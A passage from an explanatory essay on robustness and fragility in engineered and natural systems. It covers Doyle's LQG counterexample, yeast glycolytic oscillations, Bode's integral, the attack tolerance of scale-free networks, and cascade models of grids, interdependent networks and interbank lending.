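By the 1970s, engineers could calculate an optimal controller directly with the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method. It needs a linear model of the machine, the strength of the random noise acting on the machine, and a quantity to minimize that combines errors with control effort. In the resulting controller, a filter estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator acts on the estimate. If the regulator could measure the whole state exactly, it would tolerate a gain wrong by a factor of two. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full LQG controller, which relies on the estimate, has no guaranteed margin for such errors.

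His proof is a small example. The machine has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and the controller sees only x₁:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the control signal, y the measurement, w a random disturbance of strength σ, and v measurement noise of strength 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q means errors matter much more than effort. The optimal regulator multiplies its estimates of x₁ and x₂ by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter multiplies its measurement error by d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

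Suppose the control signal acts on the machine m times as strongly as the filter assumes. Doyle showed that the loop can be stable only if 1 + (1 − m)df is positive, so m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). The more aggressive the regulator and the filter are, the smaller the error they tolerate.

| q and σ | Largest tolerable excess in the control gain |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% |
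| 10,000 | 0.01% |

A similar condition limits how far the gain can fall short. Raising q or σ makes the design in this example more sensitive, although engineers at the time often raised them to make designs less sensitive. The machine is unstable without control, but Doyle noted that stable machines can have vanishing margins too.

The LQG controller is fragile for a reason similar to the forest's. It is the best possible controller for the noise and model it was given, but its cost function includes no penalty for depending on that model. Doyle's counterexample proves only that an optimal controller can be this fragile. He suggested giving up some of the filter's optimality by designing it for fictitious extra noise. In his example, this works if the noise enters where the control signal does, and making that noise very strong restores nearly all of the ideal regulator's margin. MIT lecture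 notes from 2010 still include the warning that a controller of this type may work very well at the assumed gain and be unstable if the gain is 10 percent higher or lower, along with advice to use the time the method saves to check the result.

### Why yeast oscillates

Living cells face a version of the same problem. In glycolysis, a cell breaks down sugar to make ATP, the molecule that supplies energy throughout the cell. The early steps use two ATP molecules and the later ones produce four, so the process needs its own product to run. The cell must keep its ATP level steady as demand changes, since even a brief shortage can kill it.

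ATP inhibits an enzyme in the early steps, which creates a feedback loop. When ATP runs low, the enzyme speeds up, but this at first uses even more ATP and produces more only later. If the cell reacts too strongly, the ATP level overshoots and begins to oscillate. Biologists have studied these oscillations since the 1960s and have long debated what they are for.

Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, built a model with two variables, ATP and the intermediate products. Let h be the strength of the feedback, k the rate of the later reactions, and g the strength of a further feedback through which ATP inhibits a later enzyme. If demand rises by 1 percent, ATP settles 1/(h − 1) percent lower. The level is stable only if

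0 < h − 1 < k + 2g.

When k = 3 and g = 0, ATP falls by 1 percent for each percent of extra demand at h = 2, and by half a percent at h = 3. At h = 4, the fall would be a third of a percent, but the cell starts to oscillate. Doubling k lowers this limit to a sixth of a percent but requires more enzyme or a more efficient one. Raising g to 1 instead lowers it to a fifth of a percent but requires a more complex enzyme. The oscillation serves no purpose in this model. It appears when ATP is held steadier than the cell's enzymes can support.

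These formulas assume feedback of constant strength, but Chandra and colleagues also derived a version of Bode's integral that holds for any linear controller of the early enzyme, however complex. Because the process consumes its own product, the amplification must occur mostly below a frequency equal to k in this model. In a cell with little enzyme, the amplification is therefore concentrated in a narrow band.

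To test the model, Chandra and colleagues tried to create the worst conditions for yeast. They grew cells in ethanol, which lowered the levels of the relevant enzymes, starved them briefly and then switched them to sugar without oxygen. In some cells, a molecule that tracks glycolysis fluctuated before settling down, as the model predicts for a low k. Cells grown in sugar didn't do this. No single cell kept oscillating under any condition they tried, although yeast extracts and dense suspensions of cells do. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the model's numbers, and they acknowledged its limited quantitative power.

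Eva Gehrmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a much fuller model of yeast glycolysis. Gross (2011) explains in *Untangling energy metabolism* that they traced the oscillations to the same early enzyme and found them to be a by-product of keeping ATP stable. They added that cells may since have come to use the oscillations, for example to signal to neighbouring cells that energy is plentiful.

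### Is fragility conserved?

Stein described Bode's integral as a conservation law and proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt", because a control designer, like a ditch digger, can move it but never get rid of it. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) repeats the image and adds that there is no free lunch. This reasoning could easily lead to the slogan that fragility itself is conserved, so making a system more robust in one place must make it equally fragile in another.

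The theorem doesn't support that slogan, even for the loops it covers. It fixes the area under the logarithm of the amplification, but the harm also depends on which disturbances arrive. Take the loop that cuts disturbances tenfold below 10 rad/s and amplifies them about 1.3 times from there up to 100 rad/s. Suppose the disturbances have a total power of 100 in the low band and 1 in the high band. Power goes with the square of size, so feedback reduces the total from 101 to about 2.7, even though the area is still zero. If the two bands swap powers, feedback raises the total to about 167. If the engineer had instead confined the amplification to the band between 10 and 20 rad/s, it would have been tenfold, and strong disturbances landing there would have brought the total to about 10,000.

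So a controller can remove nearly all the harm from the disturbances its designer expects, but with some added risk from others. The designer can also see exactly which frequencies the controller amplifies, whereas most unforeseen hazards can't be located in advance. Bode's integral covers disturbances of every frequency, but not failures such as a broken sensor or a numerical overflow.

Outside feedback control, the conservation of fragility is only an analogy. *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024) refers to "universal trade-offs between robustness and fragility" in living things. That may be a fair summary of many cases, but no theorem covers them all. Alderson and Doyle call Bode's formula the most explicit robust-yet-fragile law and list it alongside hard limits from other fields, such as Shannon's on communication and Turing's on computation. They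 also concede that these limits rest on largely unrelated assumptions and don't yet add up to a theory of robustness. The forest model is a counterexample to the broad claim that protection in one place must reduce it in another, since a large enough forest gives up almost nothing to get nearly complete protection from any single spark.

### Faster parts, advance warning and mixed layers

Even where the theorem holds, a designer can make the trade-off much milder by changing the hardware. If the X-29's available bandwidth had been 80 rad/s instead of 40, the minimum amplification would have fallen from about 1.75 to 1.3. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times p. In a yeast cell, extra enzyme also makes the trade-off milder.

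Advance warning also helps, because Bode's integral applies to a controller that detects a disturbance only through its effects. Chandra and colleagues point out that organisms can avoid much of this limit by sensing things at a distance, as with sight, or by anticipating regular changes such as day and night.

A designer can also combine parts with different strengths. Nakahira and colleagues, in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2019), studied how people steer quickly and accurately with nerves that are either fast or accurate. If a disturbance can push a vehicle off course by up to one unit per time step, a controller with a delay of T steps that receives R bits of information per step can't guarantee an error below

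T + 1/(2^R − 1).

A mountain biker has to absorb bumps and follow a trail. Suppose the same amount of nerve tissue can provide either a fast path that carries 1 bit per step with a delay of 1 step, or a slow path that carries 4 bits per step with a delay of 4 steps. The biker feels a bump only when it hits, but sees the trail early enough that the delay doesn't matter.

| Path for bumps | Path for the trail | Worst total error |
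|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 3.0 |
| Slow | Slow | 4.1 |
| Fast | Slow | 2.1 |
| Slow | Fast | 5.1 |

With the same resources, the right mixture outperforms both uniform arrangements, but the wrong one does worse than either. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) makes the more general point that diverse parts help only if the architecture gives each part a job it suits. Nakahira and colleagues supported their theory with a driving experiment that had only four participants. They also found that something like the waterbed effect returns under a fixed budget, because resources for one layer have to come from another.

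Mixed systems also involve a trade-off outside control engineering. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) compared mixed and uniform production systems on 48 tasks with changing demand. Even when initial conditions favoured the uniform system, the mixed system's performance varied less and held up better in extreme events. Its peak performance was modestly lower, so a buyer who compared the two only under conditions that suited the uniform system would have chosen the more fragile one.

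## Does the wiring of a network decide what it can survive?

Hubs seem to involve a similar trade-off, because they hold a network together when nodes fail at random, but removing them breaks it apart. The simulations behind this claim track only which nodes can still reach each other. Much of the later dispute is about whether connectivity alone is enough to predict how an engineered network will fail.

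### Removing nodes at random or by rank

Albert and colleagues simulated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, or an average of four links per node. In the first, they placed the links at random. They grew the second one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This rule, called preferential attachment, produces hubs. The share of nodes with k links falls roughly as 1/k³ in such a network. Physicists call a network scale-free when the number of links per node follows a power law like this one.

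They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes, which they called the diameter. In the scale-free network, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random left the diameter unchanged, but removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. The network broke into small pieces once they had removed about 18 percent of the nodes, starting with the best connected.

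A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes behaved the same way. Its diameter did not change after a random loss of 2.5 percent of the nodes, but more than tripled after the loss of the best-connected 2.5 percent. Removing about 3 percent of the nodes, starting with the best-connected, broke the network into pieces.

Albert and colleagues compared the 2.5 percent with the failure rate of Internet routers, which was 0.33 percent. But each node on their map was an autonomous system, such as the whole network of one Internet provider, and could contain hundreds of routers. The router failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often such a node disappears.

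### Why hubs protect against random loss

The effect of hubs follows from a short calculation. Suppose the nodes have fixed degrees but their links are otherwise random. A link is more likely to lead to a node with many links than to one with few. On average, the node at its end has K links, where K is the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. One of these is the link just followed, so K − 1 lead onward. If a share f of all nodes has failed, (1 − f)(K − 1) of the onward links reach a working node. A giant component exists as long as this number is above one, so it survives random loss up to

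f = 1 − 1/(K − 1).

Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived this condition in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues found a more general one that also covers attacks. Under this broader condition, a giant component exists as long as the average of k(k − 1), with every removed node counted as zero, exceeds the mean degree.

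If links are placed at random and the mean degree is 4, the mean squared degree is 20, so K is 5 and the threshold is 75 percent. If instead 90 percent of the nodes have 2 links and 10 percent have 22, the mean degree is still 4, but the mean squared degree is 52, so K is 13 and the threshold rises to 92 percent. *Compounding Vulnerability* (Cachero, 2026) reports a K of about 10 to 13 for networks grown by preferential attachment. The table applies both conditions to networks with the same number of links.

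| Network with a mean degree of 4 | K | Random loss that breaks it | Loss that breaks it if the best-connected nodes go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node has 4 links | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| Links placed at random | 5 | 75% | 36% |
| Preferential attachment | 10–13 | 89–92% | 17% |
| 90% of nodes have 2 links, 10% have 22 | 13 | 92% | 10% |

A network with more unequal degrees tolerates more random loss but less attack. The 17 percent for preferential attachment is close to the 18 percent that Albert and colleagues found by simulation.

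The preprint of their paper puts the random network's threshold at 28 percent for both random failure and attack, which is nearer to the calculated value for attack and far too low for random failure. *Nature* published the paper in 2000 and printed an *Erratum* in January 2001. A later review by Albert and Barabási, *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, gives the threshold for random failure as 1 minus the reciprocal of the mean degree, which is 75 percent for this network.

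By the calculation above, attack breaks the random network after about half as many losses as failure does, although the preprint presents the network as equally tolerant of both. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) still describes networks with fairly even degrees as responding similarly to failure and attack. That is true when every node has the same degree, but placing links at random makes degrees unequal enough for an attacker to exploit.

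### How much of the network is left?

Cohen and colleagues applied their formula to the Internet, where researchers had estimated that the share of nodes with degree k falls as 1/k^2.5. K then grows roughly as the cube root of the number of nodes, so a network of a million nodes has a K of about 100 and a threshold of 99 percent. *Network resilience*, a 2020 review, repeats this figure.

The threshold depends heavily on the largest hubs. No real node can have unlimited links, and Callaway and colleagues calculated that the threshold falls to 83 percent if the power law tails off at around 100 links.

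A giant component can also be too small to be of much use. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues simulated networks of about a million nodes with the same power law, in which the least connected nodes had a single link. The giant component held only 60 percent of the nodes before any failed. After half had failed, it held about 25 percent of the survivors, and it vanished when about 90 percent had failed. Many surviving nodes still worked but could not reach any other node because all their neighbours had failed.

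Hubs still helped in these simulations. The networks had only about 1.85 links per node. If those links had been placed at random, the giant component would have held about 75 percent of the nodes at first but vanished after a loss of 46 percent. Under light losses, the random network would have connected more nodes than the one with hubs, so an operator who expects to lose a few percent of the nodes might reasonably prefer it despite its much lower threshold.

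The size of an attack is also open to interpretation, because a small share of a network's nodes can be a large number of targets. Callaway and colleagues found that in a network whose degrees fall as 1/k^2.7, removing the 1 percent of nodes with the most links destroys the giant component. That means removing every node with more than 10 links, which would be about 100,000 nodes in their simulated networks of 10 million.

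### The same degrees, wired differently

All these formulas assume that links are random once each node's degree is fixed, but engineers choose where to put the links. Doyle and colleagues argued that this choice completely changes the answer.

A router can handle only so much data per second, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators have reason to merge the traffic of many users before sending it far. As a result, routers in the core of the network have a few fast links each. Any routers with many links sit near the edge and collect traffic from slow connections.

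Doyle and colleagues found this pattern in Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, which published its exact equipment specifications. Its core was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities, with no hubs. They reported the same pattern in other academic networks and in commercial ones, but the commercial evidence is harder for outsiders to check because the providers do not let anyone publish such details.

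They then drew four small networks with exactly the same list of degrees, including a few very high ones:

- one typical of preferential attachment;
- one in which the hubs link to each other as much as possible;
- one built around a long chain;
- one modelled on Abilene, with the high-degree routers near the edge.

For each network, they calculated how much traffic it could carry between its users without exceeding any router's capacity. The Abilene-like network carried 5.76 × 10^11 bits per second and the one with linked hubs carried 4.89 × 10^9, less than a hundredth as much. Its hubs reached capacity, which left most of the other routers idle. The network grown by preferential attachment had the same problem. The chain also performed badly, so keeping hubs out of the core is not enough to make a good network.

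To test robustness, Doyle and colleagues deleted the most important routers one after another, up to about a fifth of the total, and rerouted the traffic each time. The network with linked hubs was fragile, as Albert and colleagues would have predicted. The Abilene-like network lost capacity much more slowly, and even after substantial damage it carried more traffic than the other network had when intact. Deleting one of its high-degree routers cut off only the users attached to that router.

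This comparison shows that a list of degrees is not enough to reveal an Achilles heel. It is weaker evidence about the Internet as a whole, because the networks were toy models and Doyle and colleagues had designed one of them to perform well under the kind of traffic they then measured. They also studied routers, while Albert and colleagues had attacked a map of autonomous systems. Even if the router network has no central hubs, many providers may still depend on a few others.

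A mathematical model shows even more starkly that wiring can matter more than degrees. In *Derivation of the percolation threshold for the network model*, Pietsch studied preferential attachment in which each new node brings only one link, which produces a tree with exactly one path between any two nodes. If the tree is large enough, randomly removing any fixed share of its links, however small, destroys the giant component. A randomly wired network with the same degrees keeps a giant component unless it loses all its links. Adding even a few random links to the tree gives it the same tolerance, because the new links join the broken pieces.

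### Parts that stop and parts that misbehave

In these models, random failure and attack both remove a node from the network. Doyle and colleagues argued that the Internet handles such losses well, whatever the cause. Its protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data, allow for any component to be missing. When a router stops responding, its neighbours detect the loss and reroute traffic. Several backbones with spare capacity run in parallel, so users rarely notice when a core router fails.

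They traced the Internet's real weakness to components that keep running but misbehave, a failure they called "failing on". A router that falsely advertises a short route to some destination attracts traffic meant for it, because other routers act on the advertisement. Worms, spam and denial-of-service attacks likewise use the network's normal ability to deliver data. Ariane's active inertial unit failed on when it sent its diagnostic pattern. If the unit had gone silent, the main computer would at least not have steered by false readings.

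Good connections can make this kind of failure worse. Suppose a computer virus crosses each link from an infected machine with probability t. By the same reasoning as for the giant component, it can spread through a large part of a network only if t(K − 1) exceeds one. When K is 5, t must be above 25 percent, but when K is 13, about 8 percent is enough. The hubs that keep a network connected when machines stop also help a virus reach the machines still working. Albert and Barabási report that in an idealised, infinitely large scale-free network, an infection can spread at any transmission rate, however low.

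Doyle and colleagues supported this account with familiar examples and gave no measurements of the damage such failures do. But their account reveals a gap in the network models, in which a node is either present or absent. Even if every threshold in the table is correct, none of them shows what happens when a working node sends false information.

### How common are scale-free networks?

The original claim was appealing largely because scale-free networks were believed to be everywhere. In 2019, Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly a thousand networks from biology, technology, transport and social life, and found the strongest level of evidence for a power law in only about 4 percent. A log-normal distribution fitted most of the networks as well as a power law or better. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues objected that real data never follow a pure power law. They tested only whether the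 distribution of degrees approaches a power law in its tail, and found that scale-free networks were not rare under this looser definition.

It is uncertain whether the Internet's routers follow a power law. Doyle and colleagues argued that the reported power laws may come from misreading the measurements, and Link and colleagues noted doubts about tracing the paths that data takes between machines, the method behind many maps of the Internet.

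The threshold for random loss depends on K rather than on the exact distribution, so a log-normal distribution with a K of 13 gives the same 92 percent as a power law with the same K. Very unequal degrees are enough to make a network robust to random loss, and Artime and colleagues still describe most real networks as having them. The dispute over power laws matters more for extreme claims such as the 99 percent figure, which hold only if the power law continues up to very large hubs.

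### What reviewers conclude now

Artime and colleagues accept the basic result about hubs but add that the most critical nodes are not always the best connected. A node with few links can be the only bridge between two large parts of a network. Finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network is very hard, since even a 50-node network has about 10^15 combinations of nodes. Researchers therefore rely on approximate methods, and when Artime and colleagues compared these on many real networks, the best method varied from one network to the next. A network that survives an attack on its hubs may still fall apart when it loses a few poorly connected nodes.

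*Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that studies contradict one another even on basic questions. One study concluded that food webs withstand the loss of species better when they have more links, while another concluded that networks of species that benefit each other withstand it better with fewer links. One study found that networks are more robust when well-connected nodes link to each other, and another found the reverse for networks with several layers.

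Schwarze and colleagues use Alderson and Doyle's definition of robustness to explain that such studies conflict because they examined different systems, properties and perturbations, and measured robustness in different ways. This also explains much of the dispute over the Internet, where one side measured whether autonomous systems stayed connected and the other measured how much traffic routers could carry. Schwarze and colleagues doubt that any structural feature makes networks robust in general, so an engineer has to choose the wiring for a particular function and a particular set of failures.

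## How does a small failure spread through a whole system?

In a cascade, one node's failure causes others to fail, so the final damage can be thousands of times larger than the first fault. In a connectivity model, by contrast, removing the hubs may break up the network but never makes another node fail. How far a cascade spreads depends on how one failure leads to the next. Researchers have studied four ways in detail: a node fails because too many of its neighbours have failed, because it has to take over their work, because a partner in another network has failed, or because it lent money that a failed borrower can't repay.

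### Thresholds

Watts meant his model to apply to fashions and riots as well as power grids. In it, a node fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.18 for every node, a single failed neighbour is enough to bring down a node with five neighbours (1/5 = 0.20) but not one with six (1/6 ≈ 0.17). Watts called nodes that fail after a single neighbour fails "vulnerable" and the rest "stable". At this threshold, only nodes with five or fewer neighbours are vulnerable.

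At the start of a cascade, hardly any node has two failed neighbours, so the failure can spread only from one vulnerable node to another. It can reach a large part of the network only if the vulnerable nodes form a giant component of their own. Watts's cascade condition is therefore Callaway and colleagues' condition for attacks, except that the average of k(k − 1) now counts stable nodes as zero instead of removed ones. For links placed at random, an average degree of z and a threshold of 0.18, this becomes

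z × (probability that a node has at most three links) > 1.

The condition holds for values of z between about 1.02 and 5.76. Below this range, the network is split into small pieces, so a cascade can't spread far. Above it, most nodes have so many neighbours that the failure of one neighbour doesn't affect them.

Near the upper edge of the window, global cascades are at their rarest and largest. At z = 5.7, about half of the nodes are vulnerable, but these are the nodes with the fewest links, and many of those links lead to stable nodes. Most failures therefore stop at once. Occasionally a failure hits the connected cluster of vulnerable nodes, or a stable node next to it, and the whole cluster fails. Stable nodes then have several failed neighbours instead of one, so they fail too. In Watts's simulations, global cascades spread through nearly the entire giant component, which holds more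 than 99 percent of the nodes at this density. At z = 1.05, near the lower edge, the giant component holds only about 9 percent.

Large cascades occur only when the average number of connections per node is within a certain range, and they are hardest to predict near the top of that range. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 connections each. This is slightly above the calculated upper limit, but that limit is exact only for infinite networks. One trial brought down the whole system, and the others caused only tiny cascades. An operator who had seen only the tiny ones would have had no reason to expect the large one. Near the bottom of the range, cascade sizes follow a power law, so medium-sized cascades give some warning.

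Differences among nodes can widen or narrow the range of networks in which global cascades occur. Varied thresholds widen it, because some nodes with low thresholds also have many links and pass failures on. Varied numbers of links narrow it, because the vulnerable nodes are then the poorly connected ones, though a network with hubs is still more likely to collapse if the first failure hits a hub. In randomly linked networks near the upper edge of the range, no node has far more links than the rest, and most global cascades start at ordinary nodes because there are more of them, so protecting the best-connected nodes would do little good.

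### Overload

In Watts's model, failures spread only between neighbours, but in a network that carries traffic they can jump much further, because traffic is rerouted around a failed node. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) defines a node's load as the number of shortest paths that run through it and sets its capacity at (1 + α) times its normal load, where α is the spare capacity as a fraction of that load. When a node fails, the shortest paths change, and any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails.

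Suppose six routes connect two cities. One carries a load of 500 and the other five carry 100 each, and every route can carry 20% more than its usual load (α = 0.2). If a small route closes and the rest share its traffic equally, each takes on 20 more. The remaining small routes then carry 120, exactly their capacity, so none of them fails. If the large route closes instead, each small one has to carry 200, and all five fail.

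Motter and Lai found the same contrast in simulated scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes. When each node could handle 20 percent more than its normal load (α = 0.2), losing the most heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Losing a random node had very little effect, because most nodes carry little traffic. Even when every node could handle twice its normal load, an attack on one key node still reduced the largest connected piece by more than 20 percent.

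These networks had an average degree of only about 2, so removing a hub would have cut off many nodes even without any overload. But Motter and Lai also found severe cascades in networks where every node had at least two links and the average was about 3. With α = 0.05, losing one key node could shrink the largest connected piece to less than a tenth of its original size. When every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred at the same α.

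Losing the node with the highest load does the most damage, and that node may not have the most links. In a map of the western United States power grid with 4,941 nodes, the nodes have fairly similar numbers of links but uneven loads. Removing a heavily loaded node cut the largest connected piece to less than half its original size, even with α = 1, while removing the best-connected nodes caused no global cascade.

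Geography changes some of these results. Cwilich and Buldyrev (2022), in *Cascading traffic jamming in a two-dimensional Motter and Lai model*, scattered 20,000 nodes over a square and linked those close to each other, with an average degree of 8. Each node could carry three times its normal load. They deleted all the nodes around a random point. Deleting about 60 caused a large cascade in half of the trials. Cascades were either very small or very large, and once about 100 nodes had failed, the cascade always went on to break up the network.

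With the same α, networks with more links were easier to bring down. Cwilich and Buldyrev's rough explanation is that a dense network has more separate routes through the damaged area, and all of them must now go around its edge. With enough spare capacity, very large attacks caused fewer cascades than medium-sized ones, because they also removed much of the traffic.

The absence of medium-sized cascades may partly result from how modellers write their programs. In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) compared power-grid models that give different results on this point. Models that remove one overloaded line at a time and recalculate the flows produce blackout sizes that roughly follow a power law, as real blackout records do. Models that remove all overloaded lines at once produce mostly very small and very large blackouts. An operator therefore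 can't use the second kind of model to tell whether medium-sized failures would give any warning in a real grid.

### Networks that need each other

Power stations need a communication network to control them, and communication equipment needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this mutual dependence with two random networks of equal size. Every node has one partner in the other network, and it fails if its partner fails or if it is cut off from the giant component of its own network.

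Suppose some nodes in network A fail, along with their partners in network B. The loss cuts other nodes in A off from its giant component, so they and their partners in B also fail. This breaks up B further, which causes more nodes in A to fail, and so on until the failures stop or no working nodes are left.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and z the average degree in each network. For a single network, the equation for the giant component becomes

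S = p(1 − e^(−zS)).

For two dependent networks, the share that still works is the solution of

P = p(1 − e^(−zP))².

The square appears because a node now needs a connection to the giant component in both networks. It also makes the collapse abrupt. When S is very small, the right side of the first equation is close to pzS, so as p falls towards 1/z, the giant component can shrink gradually to nothing. When P is very small, the right side of the second equation is about pz²P², which is much smaller than P, so a small working remnant can't sustain itself.

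A single network needs p above 1/z, and two dependent networks need p above 2.46/z. With z = 4, these thresholds are 25 and 61 percent, so the pair can lose only 39 percent of its nodes, compared with 75 percent for the single network. The table gives the solutions of the two equations for z = 4.

| Nodes that survive the initial failure | Still working in a single network | Still working in two dependent networks |
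|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

Just above its threshold, the pair of networks still has 31 percent of its nodes working, and a slightly larger initial failure leaves none. Valdez and colleagues note that near this point, the cascade spreads slowly for a long time, with few nodes failing at each step, and then speeds up. An operator who recognised this slow stage could stop the cascade with few resources.

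Hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they make networks that depend on each other more vulnerable. Buldyrev and colleagues compared pairs of interdependent networks with an average of four links per node, and found that pairs with less evenly distributed links collapsed after smaller random losses. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node is cut off. For the same average number of links, a network with larger hubs also has more poorly connected nodes.

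In the model, every node depends completely on one randomly chosen partner and has no backup. Artime and colleagues report that the collapse becomes gradual again if few enough nodes depend on the other network. Making the best-connected nodes independent, for instance with their own power supply, also helps, as does pairing nodes that have similar numbers of links.

Links between networks can also prevent large cascades if they carry excess load away. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht studied this in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), using a version of the sandpile model in which an overloaded node passes one unit of load along each of its links. They joined two random networks by giving some nodes a link to the other network. When they raised the share of nodes with such a link from 0.05 percent to 7.5 percent, the chance that a cascade would spread through more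 than half of one network fell by 70 percent.

Beyond that optimum, the chance rose again. More links let in more load from the other network and raise the total load the system can hold, which feeds larger cascades. The largest cascades across both networks therefore grow as the owners add links, so an owner who adds links until their own network is safest can make the combined system more dangerous. If the two networks differ in capacity or load, only one can have its ideal number of links.

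Small cascades are more common in connected networks than in isolated ones, even at the optimal level of connection. An owner who judges a new connection by the number of small cascades would therefore reject it, even though it prevents large ones.

### Loans between banks

Banks lend to each other, so a bank that can't repay its debts may ruin its lenders. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, adapted Watts's method to this problem. A bank fails when its losses use up its capital, which is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Gai and Kapadia assumed that each bank spreads its interbank lending equally over its borrowers and recovers nothing from a borrower that fails.

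Suppose a bank has assets of 100, of which 20 are loans to other banks, and capital of 4. If it has four equal borrowers, one default costs it 5 and it fails. If it has six, one default costs it only 3.3 and it survives. Then suppose failing banks sell their other assets in a hurry and push down prices, so that this bank's remaining 80 lose 2.5 percent of their value. Its capital falls to 2, and one default would ruin it even with nine borrowers. A fall in prices can therefore make many safe banks vulnerable at the same time.

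More links make each loss easier to bear, so in a well-connected system one bank's failure rarely brings down another. But if contagion begins, a bank with many borrowers is more likely to have several of them default. In *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), Gai and Kapadia concluded that contagion in such a system can be very unlikely and still extremely widespread when it happens, as in Watts's model near its upper edge. They added that the financial system's ability to withstand fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have reassured anyone about its future.

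Their basic model has banks of equal size and links placed at random. According to *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), real interbank networks have a few very well-connected banks, which tend to deal with poorly connected ones. *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) added such features to the model. Unequal numbers of links again made the network more resistant to random failures but more vulnerable to the failure of its best-connected banks. Unequal bank sizes made contagion more likely even after random failures. In highly connected networks, giving a few big banks more capital greatly reduced the risk of contagion.

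Gai and Kapadia started each cascade with the default of one bank. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, varied the size of the initial loss and proved that the safest pattern of lending depends on that size. Their result confirms Haldane's conjecture about small and large shocks.

In a simplified example, one bank fails and ten others can each absorb a loss of 10. If one of them loses more than 10, the excess passes to the banks that lent to it, and whatever the banks cannot absorb falls on depositors and other outside creditors.

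| Who lent to the failed bank | Further failures if it owes 75 more than it can pay | Further failures if it owes 120 more than it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| All ten banks equally | 0 | 10 |
| One bank, in a ring where each bank borrows from the next | 7 | 10 |
| Five banks, which have no links to the other five | 5 | 5 |

With a shortfall of 75, the ten lenders share the loss equally, lose 7.5 each and survive. In the ring, the first lender loses 75, absorbs 10 and passes on 65, and the loss keeps moving until it reaches a bank that can absorb what remains. With a shortfall of 120, if the banks share the loss equally, every bank loses 12 and fails. The divided system now does best because its other five banks have no claims on the ones that failed.

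The ten banks together can absorb a loss of 100, so sharing losses helps only up to that amount and does harm beyond it. A regulator who tested the fully connected system with ever larger shocks would find no failures up to 100 and ten just above it. The divided system limits bank failures partly by leaving more of the loss with depositors and other outside creditors, so it's safer only when measured by how many banks fail.

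### How well do the models predict blackouts?

Electricity divides among all available routes according to their electrical properties, rather than following the shortest path or moving from a failed node to its nearest neighbours. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters on 40 areas of the eastern United States grid, with 29,261 nodes in all.

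They removed up to ten nodes from each area, at random or by rank. For each case, they calculated the connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. They then simulated the power flows, with lines shutting down when overloaded, to find how much demand the grid would fail to supply.

On average, both methods showed that attacks do more damage than random failures. In the power-flow model, removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72 percent of demand, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes and 5 percent for the ten that carried the least. But the two methods agreed poorly on individual cases. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.48 overall, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. The correlation was 0.21 for random failures and only 0.14 for removing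 the nodes with the highest load as Motter and Lai measure it, by the number of shortest paths through a node.

Many events that cut less than 10 percent of connections to generators still caused very large blackouts. Connectivity loss roughly predicted the smallest blackout that could follow but was little help in predicting how far the cascade would go. The worst attack also depended on the measure used. Removing the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths increased average path length the most, removing those with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss, and removing those that carried the most power caused the largest blackouts. An operator who relied on wiring alone could therefore protect the wrong substations.

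Hines and colleagues compared the wiring measures with a simplified simulation, not with real blackouts. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, used a physical model of the United States and southern Canadian grid, with more than 100,000 lines. They drew on 46 records of the grid's condition between 2008 and 2013, at different seasons and levels of demand. In each trial they removed three lines at random, let overloaded lines heat up and fail one at a time, and recalculated the flows after every failure. The sizes of the simulated cascades matched outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which operates part of the western grid.

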